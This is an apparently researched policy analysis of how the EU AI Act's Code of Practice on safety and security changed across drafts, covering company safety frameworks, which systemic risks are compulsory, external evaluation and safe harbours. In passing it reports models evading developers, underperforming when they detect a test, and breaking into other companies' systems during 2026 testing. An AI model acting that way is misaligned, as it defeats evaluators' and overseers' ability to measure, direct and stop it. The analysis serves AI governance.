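Civil society groups had a more basic objection to using company practice as a model. The signatories of the March 2025 letter argued that the industry frameworks were "not adequate to comply with the EU AI Act", no matter how many companies used them. By their count, only one of the nine frameworks in the chairs' explainer set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material. They said many, including Meta's and Google's, left out bias and discrimination.

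The letter's signatories were right that a common practice is not necessarily lawful. Companies had written their frameworks for a few catastrophic risks, while the Act's definition of systemic risk also covers harm to fundamental rights and society as a whole. If the chairs started from those frameworks, they were likely to leave out the same risks. But the objection is mainly about which risks companies assess. It is weaker against the method of setting thresholds, testing models and deciding whether to proceed, because companies could also use that method for some of the risks the groups wanted to add.

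### How companies changed their frameworks after the Code

The Code also began to influence company frameworks before it was finished. METR based a template for companies on the third draft and included example wording for an "unacceptable systemic risk tier". It revised the template in August 2025 to reflect the final Code, and again in November to add California's new law on advanced AI.

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows how much the Code left for companies to fill in. METR suggested a cyber tier for models that could solve, half the time, hacking challenges that would take a typical human expert eight hours. It also suggested running lighter tests each time a model's effective training compute doubled. But it warned that the Code did not prescribe these tiers or their safeguards. METR, the nonprofit that had done most to develop the idea of safety frameworks,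 evidently did not think that following the Code's structure was enough, since it wrote in the November version that it did not believe the example was state of the art or reduced risks to acceptable levels.

Google DeepMind updated its framework on 22 September 2025, about two months after the Code came out, and added a capability level for harmful manipulation. The Code may have prompted this addition, since it requires signatories to assess that risk, but Google had also been researching manipulation for some time. xAI replaced its February draft with a new framework on 20 August, three weeks after it agreed to sign the Chapter. It had also promised a framework under the Seoul commitments, so the Code was not its only reason.

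On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a second framework, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices met new legal requirements. It kept its Preparedness Framework to describe its own approach. The new document serves both as the public summary of the Framework that the Code requires and as the company's framework under California's law.

Some of its contents can be traced to the Code with confidence. It covers the Code's four specified risks and defines cyber offence in almost the same words as the Chapter. It refers to Model Reports and cites an appendix of the Code on models that are "similarly safe or safer" than earlier ones. It makes the board of OpenAI's Irish company responsible for overseeing systemic risk in the EU. Other parts follow California's law, including the definition of severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident.

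The thresholds changed less. OpenAI had fitted its existing ones into the Code's format. For biological and chemical weapons, the second tier covers models that give novices meaningful help in creating known threats, and the third covers models that help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat. These descriptions are nearly the same as those of "High" and "Critical" in the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

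Harmful manipulation required a bigger change. In April 2025, three months before the final Code, OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework. The new framework covers manipulation again, but OpenAI calls its approach "exploratory" and sets no tiers for the risk. It argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it beforehand. That may be true of influence operations, which depend on how people use a model. But Measure 4.1 requires tiers for all four specified risks, so the published framework appears to fall short of the Code on manipulation.

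OpenAI's public document also has no forecasts of when its models will reach higher tiers, though the company may have included them in the full version for the AI Office. Measure 7.6 requires an updated Model Report for the most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, but OpenAI says only that it will "determine whether to update" the report at that interval. One of the Code's exceptions covers models whose capabilities have not changed. OpenAI widens it to models whose capabilities have not "materially" changed, which gives the company more room to decide that no update is necessary.

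In *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026), published just before enforcement began, OpenAI described all this as continuity. It said that it had contributed to the Code, that the Code built on work it had advanced, and that its new framework built on the Preparedness Framework. The nearly identical weapons thresholds support that account, but the return of manipulation does not, because OpenAI had recently moved in the opposite direction. OpenAI also did not mention where its framework differs from the Code.

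Anthropic also separated its legal commitments from its own policy by publishing a Frontier Compliance Framework, which it described as largely "an evolution of practices we've followed for years". The framework's summary lists cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI, and loss of control, but not harmful manipulation. Anthropic announced the document as a response to California's law, so it may still address manipulation in what it sends to the AI Office.

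In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. It said the original had encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and had helped inform laws, including the EU's Code. But the new version weakened the part the company had once considered most notable. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development over inadequate safeguards if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

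GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counted 11 other companies that had adopted similar frameworks since 2023. It raised the concern that some of them would use Anthropic's change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, though it also said that honesty about constraints was better than promises companies would not keep. By the time the AI Office could enforce the Act, the voluntary policies had become an unreliable basis for the rule on when to proceed. As a signatory, Anthropic has still promised under Measure 4.2 to proceed only if the risks are acceptable, whether or not it is ahead of its competitors.

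## Which risks companies must assess

Under the Chapter, a company tests for, sets limits on and reduces only the systemic risks it has identified. Every signatory must assess certain compulsory risks, whatever its own analysis finds. Corporate Europe Observatory described the list of risks as one of the most contentious topics in the drafting. The main argument was about discrimination, which was compulsory in the second draft, optional in the third, and in between in the final text.

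### How the list changed

The first draft listed six systemic risks. One was the automation of AI research, which the chairs folded into loss of control five weeks later. That left five:

| Risk | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Cyber offence | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
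| Harmful manipulation | Listed | Compulsory | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Loss of control | Listed | Compulsory, as "loss of human oversight" | Compulsory | Compulsory |
| Large-scale discrimination | Listed | Compulsory | Optional | Companies must consider it |

The European Commission's second draft also had a lower tier of "additional risks for consideration", including major accidents, surveillance, privacy infringements, child sexual abuse material, non-consensual intimate images and harm to the environment. The draft was inconsistent about what companies had to do about these risks. In the list, signatories "commit to considering" them, but in the Commitment on identifying risks, signatories are only "invited" to draw from them.

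In the third draft, the chairs moved discrimination to the lower level and added two conditions. A company had to consider a lower-level risk only if it was reasonably foreseeable, and had to assess it fully only if it was "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Tech Policy Press' *Human Rights Are Universal, Not Optional* lists the four risks that stayed compulsory and some of the optional ones, including risks to democratic processes and financial stability.

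Critics overstated parts of this change. *Civil society's urgent warning* complained that the third draft had downgraded the risks of child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images, but both had been on the lower level since December. CDT wrote that the draft left out environmental risk altogether, although the optional list mentioned it. The chairs demoted only one compulsory risk, discrimination. However, the new conditions did weaken the duty to assess the other risks on the lower level.

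In the final text, the chairs replaced the lower level with a process. Measure 2.1, in the Future of Life Institute's copy, requires a company to start from five types of risk: those to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The company lists the risks of each type that its model could pose, drawing on examples such as discrimination, loss of privacy and child sexual abuse material. It then analyses the nature and sources of each risk and decides which are systemic. The four specified systemic risks are included automatically.

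Appendix 1.2 limits how the company can decide this by giving three essential characteristics of a systemic risk: it is specific to high-impact capabilities, it has a significant impact on the EU market, and its impact can spread at scale through the products built on the model. The first was also the main condition in the third draft. A signatory therefore has to consider discrimination, but it can still conclude that discrimination is not a systemic risk of its model and do nothing more about it under the Chapter.

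### What Google and Microsoft asked for

In papers sent to national governments, Google and Microsoft used identical words to ask for "large-scale, illegal discrimination" to become an optional risk. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, who saw the papers, do not date them, but the companies were responding to the split between compulsory and optional risks, which the chairs introduced on 19 December 2024. The chairs made the requested change on 11 March 2025.

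The two campaign groups concluded that Google and Microsoft had coordinated their positions, though the shared wording could also have come from a trade association that both belonged to. The source matters little for judging influence, because either way two of the largest providers made the same precise request.

The groups also thought the two-level list had created an opportunity for lobbyists. This is plausible, because a company would look bad asking to remove discrimination from a code on AI risk but could present moving it to another list as tidying up.

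The second draft also gave companies a practical reason to object, because it required them to set an unacceptable level for every risk they identified. For illegal discrimination, this meant stating in writing how much was acceptable, which few company lawyers would want to do.

### Two readings of "systemic risk"

Companies and the chairs had a legal argument for the change, which depends on the AI Act's definition of systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market because of the models' reach or because of negative effects on, among other things, fundamental rights. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models.

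On the narrow reading, a risk must meet both conditions. Harm to fundamental rights is one way to meet the condition about impact, but the risk must also be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Bias doesn't meet this second condition because much weaker models are biased too. The risk that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen does meet it, because weaker models can't do this.

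CDT, the signatories of the civil society letter and several of the Act's own negotiators rejected this reading. Their best argument was Recital 110, where the legislators explain what they meant by systemic risk and mention harmful bias and discrimination. If bias can never be specific to advanced capabilities, it is hard to see why they included it. They also wrote that systemic risks increase with a model's reach as well as its capabilities. An advanced model may be no more biased than an old one but affect far more people, because thousands of companies build products on it.

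CDT drew further support from other parts of the Act. Providers must report serious incidents, which include breaches of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. Under Article 41, the Commission can write its own rules if a technical standard does not sufficiently address fundamental rights. CDT found it "perplexing" that this failure could be a reason to reject a standard but not a code.

CDT also argued that a model above the Act's threshold is already likely to have a large impact, so the chairs should not have added a second test requiring each risk to arise from the model's advanced capabilities. This argument is weaker. Article 55 requires companies to assess "systemic risks", not every risk of a model with systemic risk, and the Act's own definition of systemic risk includes the condition about capabilities.

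Finally, CDT argued that discrimination does arise from advanced capabilities. It cited research in which larger models understood African American English better but could also be more prejudiced against people who used it. This is good evidence that progress in AI does not automatically remove bias, but it does not show that only the most advanced models have the problem. The final Code makes the same distinction by listing "specific to advanced capabilities" as an essential characteristic of systemic risk and "grows with a model's capabilities" as a contributing one.

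In a letter to Virkkunen published on 25 March 2025, the negotiators expressed "great concern" about the third draft. Corporate Europe Observatory counted eight current and former members of the European Parliament as signatories, but the civil society letter also mentions the Spanish presidency, which had negotiated the Act for national governments. According to the civil society letter, the negotiators argued that any risk that meets the definition is already significant because of its reach or effects, so the Code should not narrow the definition further.

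The legislators knew what they had meant to write, but their statements a year after passing the law have limited legal weight. A recital can help to interpret an article but cannot override it. A court could reasonably choose either the narrow reading, which fits the words of Article 3(65) better, or the broad one, which fits the rest of the Act better.

The chairs also did not apply the narrow reading strictly. They kept manipulation and cyber offence compulsory even though older models can write propaganda and help with simple hacking, but limited both risks to their most serious forms, such as "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks". They could have narrowed the discrimination risk in a similar way, for example to bias that is hard to detect or that spreads through many products at once.

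### Whether other laws cover discrimination

The chairs gave a second reason in the third draft. They accepted that the optional risks were serious but thought that other laws would address them better: the AI Act's rules on finished AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act for online platforms, and the Digital Markets Act for the most powerful technology companies. A related argument, reported and disputed in the civil society letter, was that risks to rights are clearer once somebody has built a product.

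CDT went through these laws one by one and found gaps in all of them:

- **The AI Act's rules on systems** apply only if the product falls into a regulated category. Even then, the product's maker has to deal only with risks that it can reasonably reduce through the design of the product or by providing technical information, and it usually cannot retrain somebody else's model.
- **The GDPR** covers some models, but regulators decide case by case whether a model contains personal data.
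- **The Digital Services Act** requires assessments of risks to fundamental rights only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
- **The Digital Markets Act** applies only to companies that the Commission has designated as gatekeepers, and it contains no duty to assess risks to fundamental rights.

The third draft also did not require model providers to share much information with the companies that build on their models. Providers had to document what they did to detect bias, but did not have to share this documentation with those companies. CDT concluded that the companies would be solely responsible for finding and fixing bias, without the information they needed to do it.

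Several organisations made the same point. Gaia Marcus directs the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation that also signed the civil society letter. She compared models to car engines, for which regulators set safety standards instead of leaving each carmaker to discover the faults. The letter's signatories cited a list of model hazards by MLCommons, an engineering consortium, as proof that developers can look for such problems in the model itself. CAIDP, an AI policy nonprofit that belonged to three of the working groups, warned that the draft was moving away from the spirit of the Act.

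The engine comparison holds for some kinds of bias. A model provider can give its model the same CV under different names and see whether the scores change. But how unfair a product is also depends on its instructions, the data its maker adds, and whether a person checks the results, and the provider may not know these things. The chairs were right that a provider cannot assess the whole risk, but that doesn't mean it should assess none of it.

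### An example: a model that ranks job applicants unfairly

Suppose a signatory's most advanced model has an unintended bias and gives lower scores to job applicants whose names suggest that they belong to an ethnic minority. A software company has built the model into a recruitment tool that hundreds of employers use.

The second draft would have required a signatory to assess the risk of large-scale illegal discrimination before release. "Widespread use of models in high-stakes automated decision systems" was one of the draft's examples of this risk. The signatory would have worked out how biased scores could lead to people losing jobs, tested the model, estimated the risk and compared it with the unacceptable level in its Framework. Its Model Report would have described the risk with and without safeguards. But the signatory would have set the unacceptable level itself, so it might still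 have released the model unchanged. The draft also excluded intentional misuse from this risk, so the signatory would not have had to cover employers who deliberately used the model to discriminate.

Under the third draft, the signatory would have asked whether unfair ranking was reasonably foreseeable, which it clearly was, and then whether the risk was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities. If the signatory noted that older models also score some names lower, it could have stopped there, without testing the model for bias or setting any limit. This example supports CDT's argument that the draft "actively dissuades" companies from assessing such risks.

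Under the final text, the signatory must consider discrimination in its analysis, along with what it knows about similar models, past incidents and the model's "discriminatory bias", which Appendix 1.3 lists as a possible source of systemic risk. It can still reach the same conclusion as under the third draft, but it must now record its key decisions and show them to the AI Office on request, so a careless dismissal could cause it problems later. If it decides that the risk is systemic, it must develop scenarios, test the model and decide whether the risk is acceptable, though it may use criteria other than risk tiers.

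The final text could also apply after a model's release. If the signatory learns that its model has contributed to a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, it may have to report a serious incident within 15 days. It must consider that incident the next time it identifies risks. This route would bring discrimination into the risk assessment only after applicants had lost out on jobs.

The chairs' argument about other laws should be strongest for the recruitment tool, because the AI Act treats recruitment as a high-risk use. But the Act's rules for high-risk uses will not apply until December 2027, which the chairs could not have known in March 2025. Until the rules apply, the Act does not require the tool's maker to check it for bias, though employers still have to obey ordinary discrimination law.

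### Why loss of control stayed on the list

Discrimination by AI was already well documented in 2025, while people losing control of an advanced model was mostly a prediction, which might make loss of control seem the easier risk to remove. CDT (2024) made this argument in its comments on the first draft and asked the chairs to reconsider how they weighed the probability of "theoretical" risks against their potentially catastrophic scale. It also wanted a broader description of discrimination, without the words "large-scale", but the chairs kept those words in the second draft.

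CDT wanted the chairs to weigh the risks differently. The signatories of the March 2025 letter, including CDT, wanted to add risks to the list and did not ask the chairs to remove loss of control. The clearest company criticism of the compulsory list came from Hugging Face, which had a place in the provider workshops. Its *EU AI Act* (2025) objected that the third draft would "enshrine two of the most problematic categories of systemic risk". Loss of control may have been one of them, since it was among the most speculative of the four. Google and Microsoft are not known to have asked for loss of control to be removed.

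AI-safety nonprofits also supported including loss of control, and Anthropic's own policy already covered part of it. Given their backgrounds, several of the chairs did not need persuading that the risk was serious.

The law, as the chairs read it, also gave loss of control more support than bias. Recital 110 mentions bias, problems of control and models that copy themselves. But of the two risks, only loss of control fits the chairs' narrow reading of the definition in Article 3(65), because a model has to be very capable before it can evade its developers or improve itself.

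The chairs then made the risk more specific. The second draft described an "inability to oversee and control" powerful autonomous AI and put the word "deceive" in quotation marks. The final text covers people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model", and its glossary defines deception to include a model underperforming when it detects a test. In 2026, models broke into other companies' systems during testing, which made the risk look much less theoretical than it did to CDT in 2024.

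### How far lobbying explains the change

The case for company influence is stronger here than for most changes to the Chapter. Google and Microsoft named one risk and said where they wanted it moved. The chairs moved it there and left every other compulsory risk where it was.

The legal argument does not fully explain why the chairs applied the "specific to high-impact capabilities" condition more strictly in March than in December. The Act had not changed, and the second draft already included that condition among the considerations for choosing risks, but the chairs had still put discrimination on the compulsory list.

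No public document shows which source mattered most. The companies' papers are an obvious candidate, because national governments received them and also met the chairs. The European Commission's third draft records 336 submissions on the second draft, any of which could have contained the same point. The AI Office could also have raised it in its legal advice to the chairs.

There is also good evidence that the chairs believed in the narrow reading. In their closing statement, they called specificity to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of the Act's definition. They wrote this after the text was finished, when they had no further reason to make concessions to companies. The narrow reading also matched their view that the rules should focus on a few leading developers.

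Changes made after March suggest that pressure from the other side also worked. The letter's signatories had complained that companies would select risks instead of investigating them, and had asked for fundamental rights to be added to "the list of types of systemic risk". The final text requires a structured process for identifying risks, and its list of types includes fundamental rights. The five types are also the five areas named in Article 3(65), so the chairs may have been responding to the negotiators, who had accused them of misreading that article. Both groups had wanted more, and neither got discrimination restored to the compulsory list.

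The most likely explanation is that Google and Microsoft lobbied on a point where the chairs already had legal doubts. Their lobbying probably affected when discrimination was removed from the list, and perhaps whether it was removed. It explains much less about why the other four risks stayed, which were close to the chairs' priorities and easier to defend under the narrow reading.

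## Testing by independent outside evaluators

A company that has identified a systemic risk must test how much its model adds to that risk. It has the model, the computing power and the staff who know the model best, so it will normally do much of the testing itself. But it also wants to release the model, possibly before a competitor does. The drafting dispute was over whether independent outsiders also had to test the model.

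Article 55 of the AI Act requires companies to evaluate their models but does not specify who should do it, and Recital 114 mentions "internal or independent external testing". The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models in first draft* pointed out that the Act did not yet provide for the external audits the chairs were proposing. The chairs later wrote that their rule was in line with their interpretation of Recital 114. That interpretation is possible, but a company could reply that the word "or" lets it choose internal testing.

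### What companies and nonprofits wanted

The chairs summarised the objections in the second and third drafts without naming the organisations that made them. According to the second draft, providers were concerned that outside evaluation of AI models was still a young field. They feared that compulsory testing would lead to "a de facto pre-approval regime", in which a company would need an outsider's permission to release its product. They also thought it might be unnecessary and onerous. After the second draft, some participants added that companies might have to work with evaluators who would not agree to protect their trade secrets.

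Thorough outside testing can also create new opportunities for theft, because an evaluator may need a version of the model without safeguards or a view of its internal workings. In the third draft, the chairs told companies to give evaluators the least access that still allowed rigorous testing.

Other participants wanted compulsory outside testing before release, because companies would otherwise be the only judges of their own models. CDT Europe also wanted evaluators to be able to question a company's choice of risks. Some technology industry bodies called the third draft's rules on outside testing "burdensome", according to Slaughter and May's *AI Act's new GPAI Code out finally*. CCIA Europe still objected to external evaluation when the final text came out.

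The shortage of evaluators was a good reason to phase in the rule, but a weaker reason to make testing voluntary, since few organisations will train evaluators for work that companies may never commission. The fear of pre-approval was an even weaker reason, because none of the four texts let evaluators block a release.

### How the rule changed

| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft | Final text |
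|---|---|---|---|---|
| **When companies need outside testing before release** | Before release, to a "sufficient" extent | If they cannot show that the model adds no risk beyond models already on the EU market, or lack the expertise to assess it | For every identified systemic risk, with exemptions | For every identified systemic risk, with exemptions |
| **Exemption for similar models** | None | Part of the test above | "Safely derived" or similarly safe models | "Similarly safe or safer" models |
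| **If they find no evaluator** | No rule | Rely on internal assessment and explain why | Take the extra uncertainty into account | Take the extra uncertainty into account and explain why |
| **Expected search** | No rule | A good-faith effort, including an early search | For example, a public call of at least two weeks | For example, a public call of 20 business days |
| **What outsiders do** | Test the model, and possibly review the company's evidence | Relevant parts of the risk assessment | Risk assessments, including model evaluations | Model evaluations |
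| **Start date for this rule** | None | None | 2 November 2025 | None |

The European Commission's first draft included a short, vague requirement that companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and appropriate third parties. The chairs asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary or counterproductive, and how the Code should allow for "the current immaturity of the industry".

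Commitment 16 of the second draft was the chairs' first detailed account of when a company would need outside testing. The requirement applied separately to each risk, so testing might be needed for cyber offence but not for biological weapons. To ease fears that models would need approval before release, the chairs required a company to submit the results only when it released the model, and let it disagree with the evaluator if it explained why in its Model Report. Evaluators could be based outside the EU, which gave companies more to choose from.

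The third draft generally required companies to obtain an outside assessment before release "unless the model can be deemed sufficiently safe", in the wording of the European Commission's list of Commitments. The chairs dropped the separate requirement for companies that lacked expertise, but a company that relied on its model's similarity to another still needed suitably qualified people to compare the two.

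The chairs made several concessions at the same time and explained them in the European Commission's third draft. They added the start date of 2 November 2025 in response to concerns that there were too few evaluators. They let companies turn down evaluators who would not protect confidential information. They also clarified that the AI Office would not necessarily have a role in testing before release, because companies could choose any evaluator that met the criteria.

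The final text kept the general rule and dropped the grace period, though the AI Office could not enforce the Act's duties until August 2026 anyway. It also doubled the length of the suggested public call. Two other changes weakened the rule.

First, the Code now requires companies to use outside evaluators only for "model evaluations", whereas the third draft required them for "systemic risk assessments, including model evaluations". An outside evaluator may test how well a model can hack, but the company does not have to let outsiders assess whether its attack scenarios are realistic or its risk tiers sensible. CDT Europe had requested the opposite.

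Second, the third draft exempted companies that "fail to identify" a qualified evaluator, while the final text exempts those that "fail to appoint" one. A company that finds a suitable evaluator but cannot agree on dates or terms could now argue that it is exempt. The chairs did not publish a reason for either change.

### What the final text requires

The main rule, in Appendix 3.5 of the Chapter, requires companies to have qualified outsiders evaluate the model in addition to doing their own evaluations. In the Future of Life Institute's copy, evaluators need expertise in the risk in question, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. If they need access to commercial secrets, they must also agree to protect them.

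The Code defines an independent evaluator as one that has no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company and reaches its conclusions free from the company's control. The definition leaves unclear whether a fee counts as financial dependence. One payment probably doesn't, but an organisation that earned most of its income from testing a single developer's models would have trouble claiming independence. Evaluators may also hesitate to publish harsh findings about a company whose next model they hope to test.

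Appendix 3.4 covers what companies must provide to evaluation teams, whether internal or external:

- **Access.** This includes, where appropriate, the model's raw outputs, its internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering) and the version with the fewest safeguards.
- **Information.** Evaluators may need the system prompt, relevant training data and earlier test results.
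- **Time.** At least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and testing methods.
- **Resources.** Teams need enough computing power, staff and engineering support, partly so that they can find bugs that make a model look less capable than it is.

Access to a version of the model with few safeguards matters because the public version may refuse to answer a dangerous question that it could answer well. An evaluator who saw only refusals would not learn what a person could do with the model after getting around the safeguards.

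The 20 business days are an example, not a fixed minimum. In the third draft, the time needed also depended on how close the tested version was to the one the company would release. Appendix 3.4 leaves out this factor, so an evaluator could spend four weeks on a version that the company then improves before release.

The company must include any available reports from outside evaluators in its Model Report, subject to existing confidentiality obligations. It must also explain why it chose those evaluators, what access they had, and whether and how their input affected the decision to release the model. The company can instead arrange for the evaluators to tell the AI Office directly what access they had. This could be a useful check, since an evaluator is more likely than the company to report that the time for testing was too short.

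### When a company can skip outside testing

The exemption for a "similarly safe or safer" model depends on comparing it with an older one, called the safe reference model. Appendix 2 sets conditions for both models.

A model can serve as the reference if it was on the market before the Chapter's publication on 10 July 2025. A later model qualifies if it has gone through the full risk assessment, the company found its risks acceptable and the AI Office has its Model Report. In either case, the company must know enough about the model and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

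The new model must then pass three tests for the risk in question:

1. The company does not foresee any materially different way in which the risk could cause harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from negligible differences or minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. There are no known differences between the models, or other reasonable grounds, that suggest a material increase in risk.

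This is sensible for a smaller, cheaper version of a model that outsiders have already tested, because repeating the work would take up scarce evaluators' time and teach them little. It should rarely help a company releasing a clearly more capable model, because that model would fail the second test.

The exemption has two weaknesses. First, outsiders may never have tested the reference model, since any model on the market before 10 July 2025 could qualify. The third draft's cut-off was 2 May, so the change added models such as Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus, released later in May. Second, small increases in risk can accumulate, because Appendix 2 does not expressly forbid a company from comparing each new model with the previous one. The appendix does require a safety margin for uncertainty, and the AI Office could object if a series of minor increases added up to a material one.

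Companies cannot easily use a competitor's model as the reference, because they need "sufficient visibility" into its characteristics, such as its architecture, capabilities and safeguards. Under Appendix 2, a company is assumed to have this visibility into its own models, and into any model for which it has the weights and all the other information needed for a full risk assessment. For a rival's closed model, the company would have to show in some other way that it has sufficient visibility. If a reference model later loses its status, a company has six months to find another or complete the steps it had skipped.

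The other exemption, for a company that cannot appoint an evaluator, is easier to misuse because it can apply even to the most dangerous model a company has built. The company must have searched early and promptly notified any evaluators it identified. It must also treat the missing evaluation as a source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the exemption in its Model Report. A strict regulator could ask why a well-funded company failed to find an evaluator when its competitors had succeeded. But if the AI Office accepts the explanation, the company can release the model without outside testing.

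### How long the process takes

Suppose a signatory has built its most capable model so far and has no evaluator ready. It holds a public call for 20 business days, chooses an evaluator immediately and allows 20 business days for testing. It releases the model as soon as the tests end. A second evaluator gets access on the day of release and also tests for 20 business days.

| Time | What happens |
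|---|---|
| Weeks 1–4 | The company holds a public call for evaluators |
| Weeks 5–8 | The first evaluator tests the model |
| End of week 8 | The company releases the model and sends the AI Office a full or interim Model Report |
| End of week 11 | Last date for the full report, if the company sent an interim one |
| End of week 12 | The second evaluator tells the company what it has found |
| End of week 18 | The company can normally no longer hold back publication of those findings |

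The outside evaluation takes eight weeks, but it doesn't have to delay the release by that long, because the company can hold the call for evaluators while it is still training the model, and outsiders can work at the same time as its own staff. A company with a regular evaluator doesn't need a call, so it needs only the four weeks of testing. In practice, choosing an evaluator, agreeing a contract and dealing with any problems the tests revealed would also take some time.

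A company with a similarly safe model is exempt from all eight weeks and from giving outside evaluators free access after release. If the model is similarly safe for only some risks, the evaluator tests the others. A company that fails to appoint an evaluator spends four weeks on the call and none on outside testing, so it could release its model sooner than a company that found an evaluator through a call.

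The AI Office might also first read the outside evaluators' own reports three weeks after the public has started using a model. If the AI Office considers a company to be acting in good faith, the company can send an interim Model Report first and the full one up to 15 business days late. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how outside input affected its decision, but it does not have to include the evaluators' reports.

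### Access and legal protection after release

People often discover what a model can do only after its release, when many more people are trying it out. An outside researcher may need to imitate an attacker to find a weakness, for example by getting a chatbot to explain how to make a weapon. This can break the company's terms of use, so the company could close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

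Computer security researchers have long faced a similar problem, and some software companies offer a "safe harbour", a promise not to take action against people who look for flaws in good faith. In March 2024, Shayne Longpre and other academics proposed a legal and technical safe harbour for AI research, to protect researchers from lawsuits and account suspensions. One of them, Rishi Bommasani, later became a vice-chair of the Code's working group on transparency and copyright.

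Eight months after that proposal, the first draft of the Code included "assurances of non-retaliation against legitimate research activity", and the chairs asked when "research safe harbors" would be appropriate. In the second draft, they told companies with closed models to create a safe harbour. The third draft called for a "legal and technical safe harbour regime", nearly the same phrase the academics had used. The final text doesn't use the term, but companies promise under Measure 3.5 not to take "any legal or technical retaliation" against outside evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find.

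The wording makes the academic proposal a likely source, though Bommasani was not one of the nine chairs who drafted the Chapter and the idea was already familiar from computer security. This rule couldn't delay a product, so companies had less reason to resist it than the rule on testing before release. The chairs recorded that few respondents had objected to this rule in the first draft.

To keep the protection, evaluators must:

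- not intentionally disrupt the model's availability without permission;
- not intentionally access or use confidential user data in breach of EU law, and limit and delete any such data they do access;
- not intentionally use their access for activities that pose a significant risk to public safety;
- not use their findings to threaten anyone;
- follow the company's published procedure for reporting vulnerabilities.

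That procedure must let evaluators publish their findings within 30 business days (six weeks) of the company learning about them, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for example because publication would materially increase the risk. The 30-business-day limit is between the 60 days in the second draft and the 30 days in the third.

Measure 3.5 also requires companies to give an "adequate number" of evaluators free access to the model, including its chain of thought, if available, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Companies must publish their criteria for selecting evaluators, and they may not train their models on the test data without permission. The second draft had required companies to offer "non-restrictive access", which some participants found worrying, and included a KPI with a target of 30 days for granting a request. The final text has no deadline, so a company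 could take months to process an application.

The protection seems to cover only evaluators who receive access under Measure 3.5, so a student who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary account may not be protected. The academics had wanted broader protection, partly because they thought companies' own access programmes were no substitute for independent research.

The second draft guaranteed that outsiders who test a model before release could report their results independently and without retaliation. Appendix 3.5 of the final text has no such guarantee, so these evaluators depend mainly on their contracts. Partnership on AI was still asking for legal protection for evaluators after the final text appeared.

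### Outside testing since August 2025

In August 2026, the AI Office asked its first formal questions about safety, which covered outside evaluators' access and what companies did with the evaluators' recommendations. A Model Report should already cover access and explain how outside input affected the release decision. The AI Office may have been checking what companies had told it, or the companies' reports may have been incomplete.

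The public cannot normally see these reports. The summaries that companies publish under Measure 10.2 must describe the results of the risk assessment and the safeguards in general terms, but companies do not have to name the evaluators or say how long the tests lasted. A company may include these details in a system card, and evaluators may publish their own reports. The name of a respected evaluator is not enough to show that the company complied with Appendix 3.5, because a reader would also need to know which risks the evaluator tested, on which version of the model, for how long and with what access.

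A year after the Code's publication, the AI Office was still working out who should count as an evaluator. Until it gives clear guidance, a company can defend a fairly wide range of choices, including a decision that no suitable evaluator was available.

Despite these weaknesses, the Code kept the substance of the obligation to have outsiders test the most important models before release. A signatory with a clearly more capable model must have outsiders test it for each systemic risk, or show that it tried and failed to appoint them. Companies that wanted outside testing to be voluntary failed to secure that, but they had more success with the conditions, including confidentiality, their choice of evaluator and their freedom to disagree with the results.

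The chairs' explanations make it possible to link several of those conditions to complaints about earlier drafts. In the second draft, the chairs said the complaints about pre-approval and the shortage of evaluators came from providers. This is good evidence that companies influenced how outside testing works. There is no similar evidence that they influenced the late decision to limit outsiders to model evaluations, which may have reduced outsiders' role more than any of the earlier concessions.

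## Security, whistleblowing, public reporting and other duties across the four texts

Signatories must also protect their models from theft, put people in charge of managing systemic risk, report serious incidents and, in some cases, publish their findings. The chairs rewrote all of these duties between November 2024 and July 2025.

The most detailed industry-side request about these duties is *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a short submission in the German parliament's lobby register, which covers lobbying of both the parliament and the government. The submission does not name the organisation that wrote it, but it argues from a model developer's point of view. Google and Microsoft also took their objections on discrimination to national governments, so lobbying them was probably common.

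In the table, "none known" means that there is no public record of a reason or a request.

| Duty | Change from the drafts to the final text | Result | Drafters' stated reason | Documented request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KPIs | More than 40 in the second draft, none from the third | Removed | Stronger reporting duties instead | *Key opportunities for improvement* opposed targets for engineering hours |
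| Whistleblowing | From a separate Commitment to examples in Measure 8.3 | Weakened | None known | None known for weakening it |
| Publication | From redacted documents to summaries, where necessary | Weakened | No legal basis for requiring more | Providers wanted less, nonprofits more |
| Security | From a RAND level to the company's own goal, with a minimum attacker | Minimum kept, other parts weakened | None known | *Key opportunities for improvement* wanted more flexible measures |
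| Responsibility for risk | From executive and board ownership to four defined roles | Strengthened | Respondents wanted robust oversight and room for different structures | Unnamed stakeholders |
| Incident reports | From "without undue delay" to deadlines of 2 to 15 days | Strengthened | Respondents wanted clarity | Unnamed respondents |
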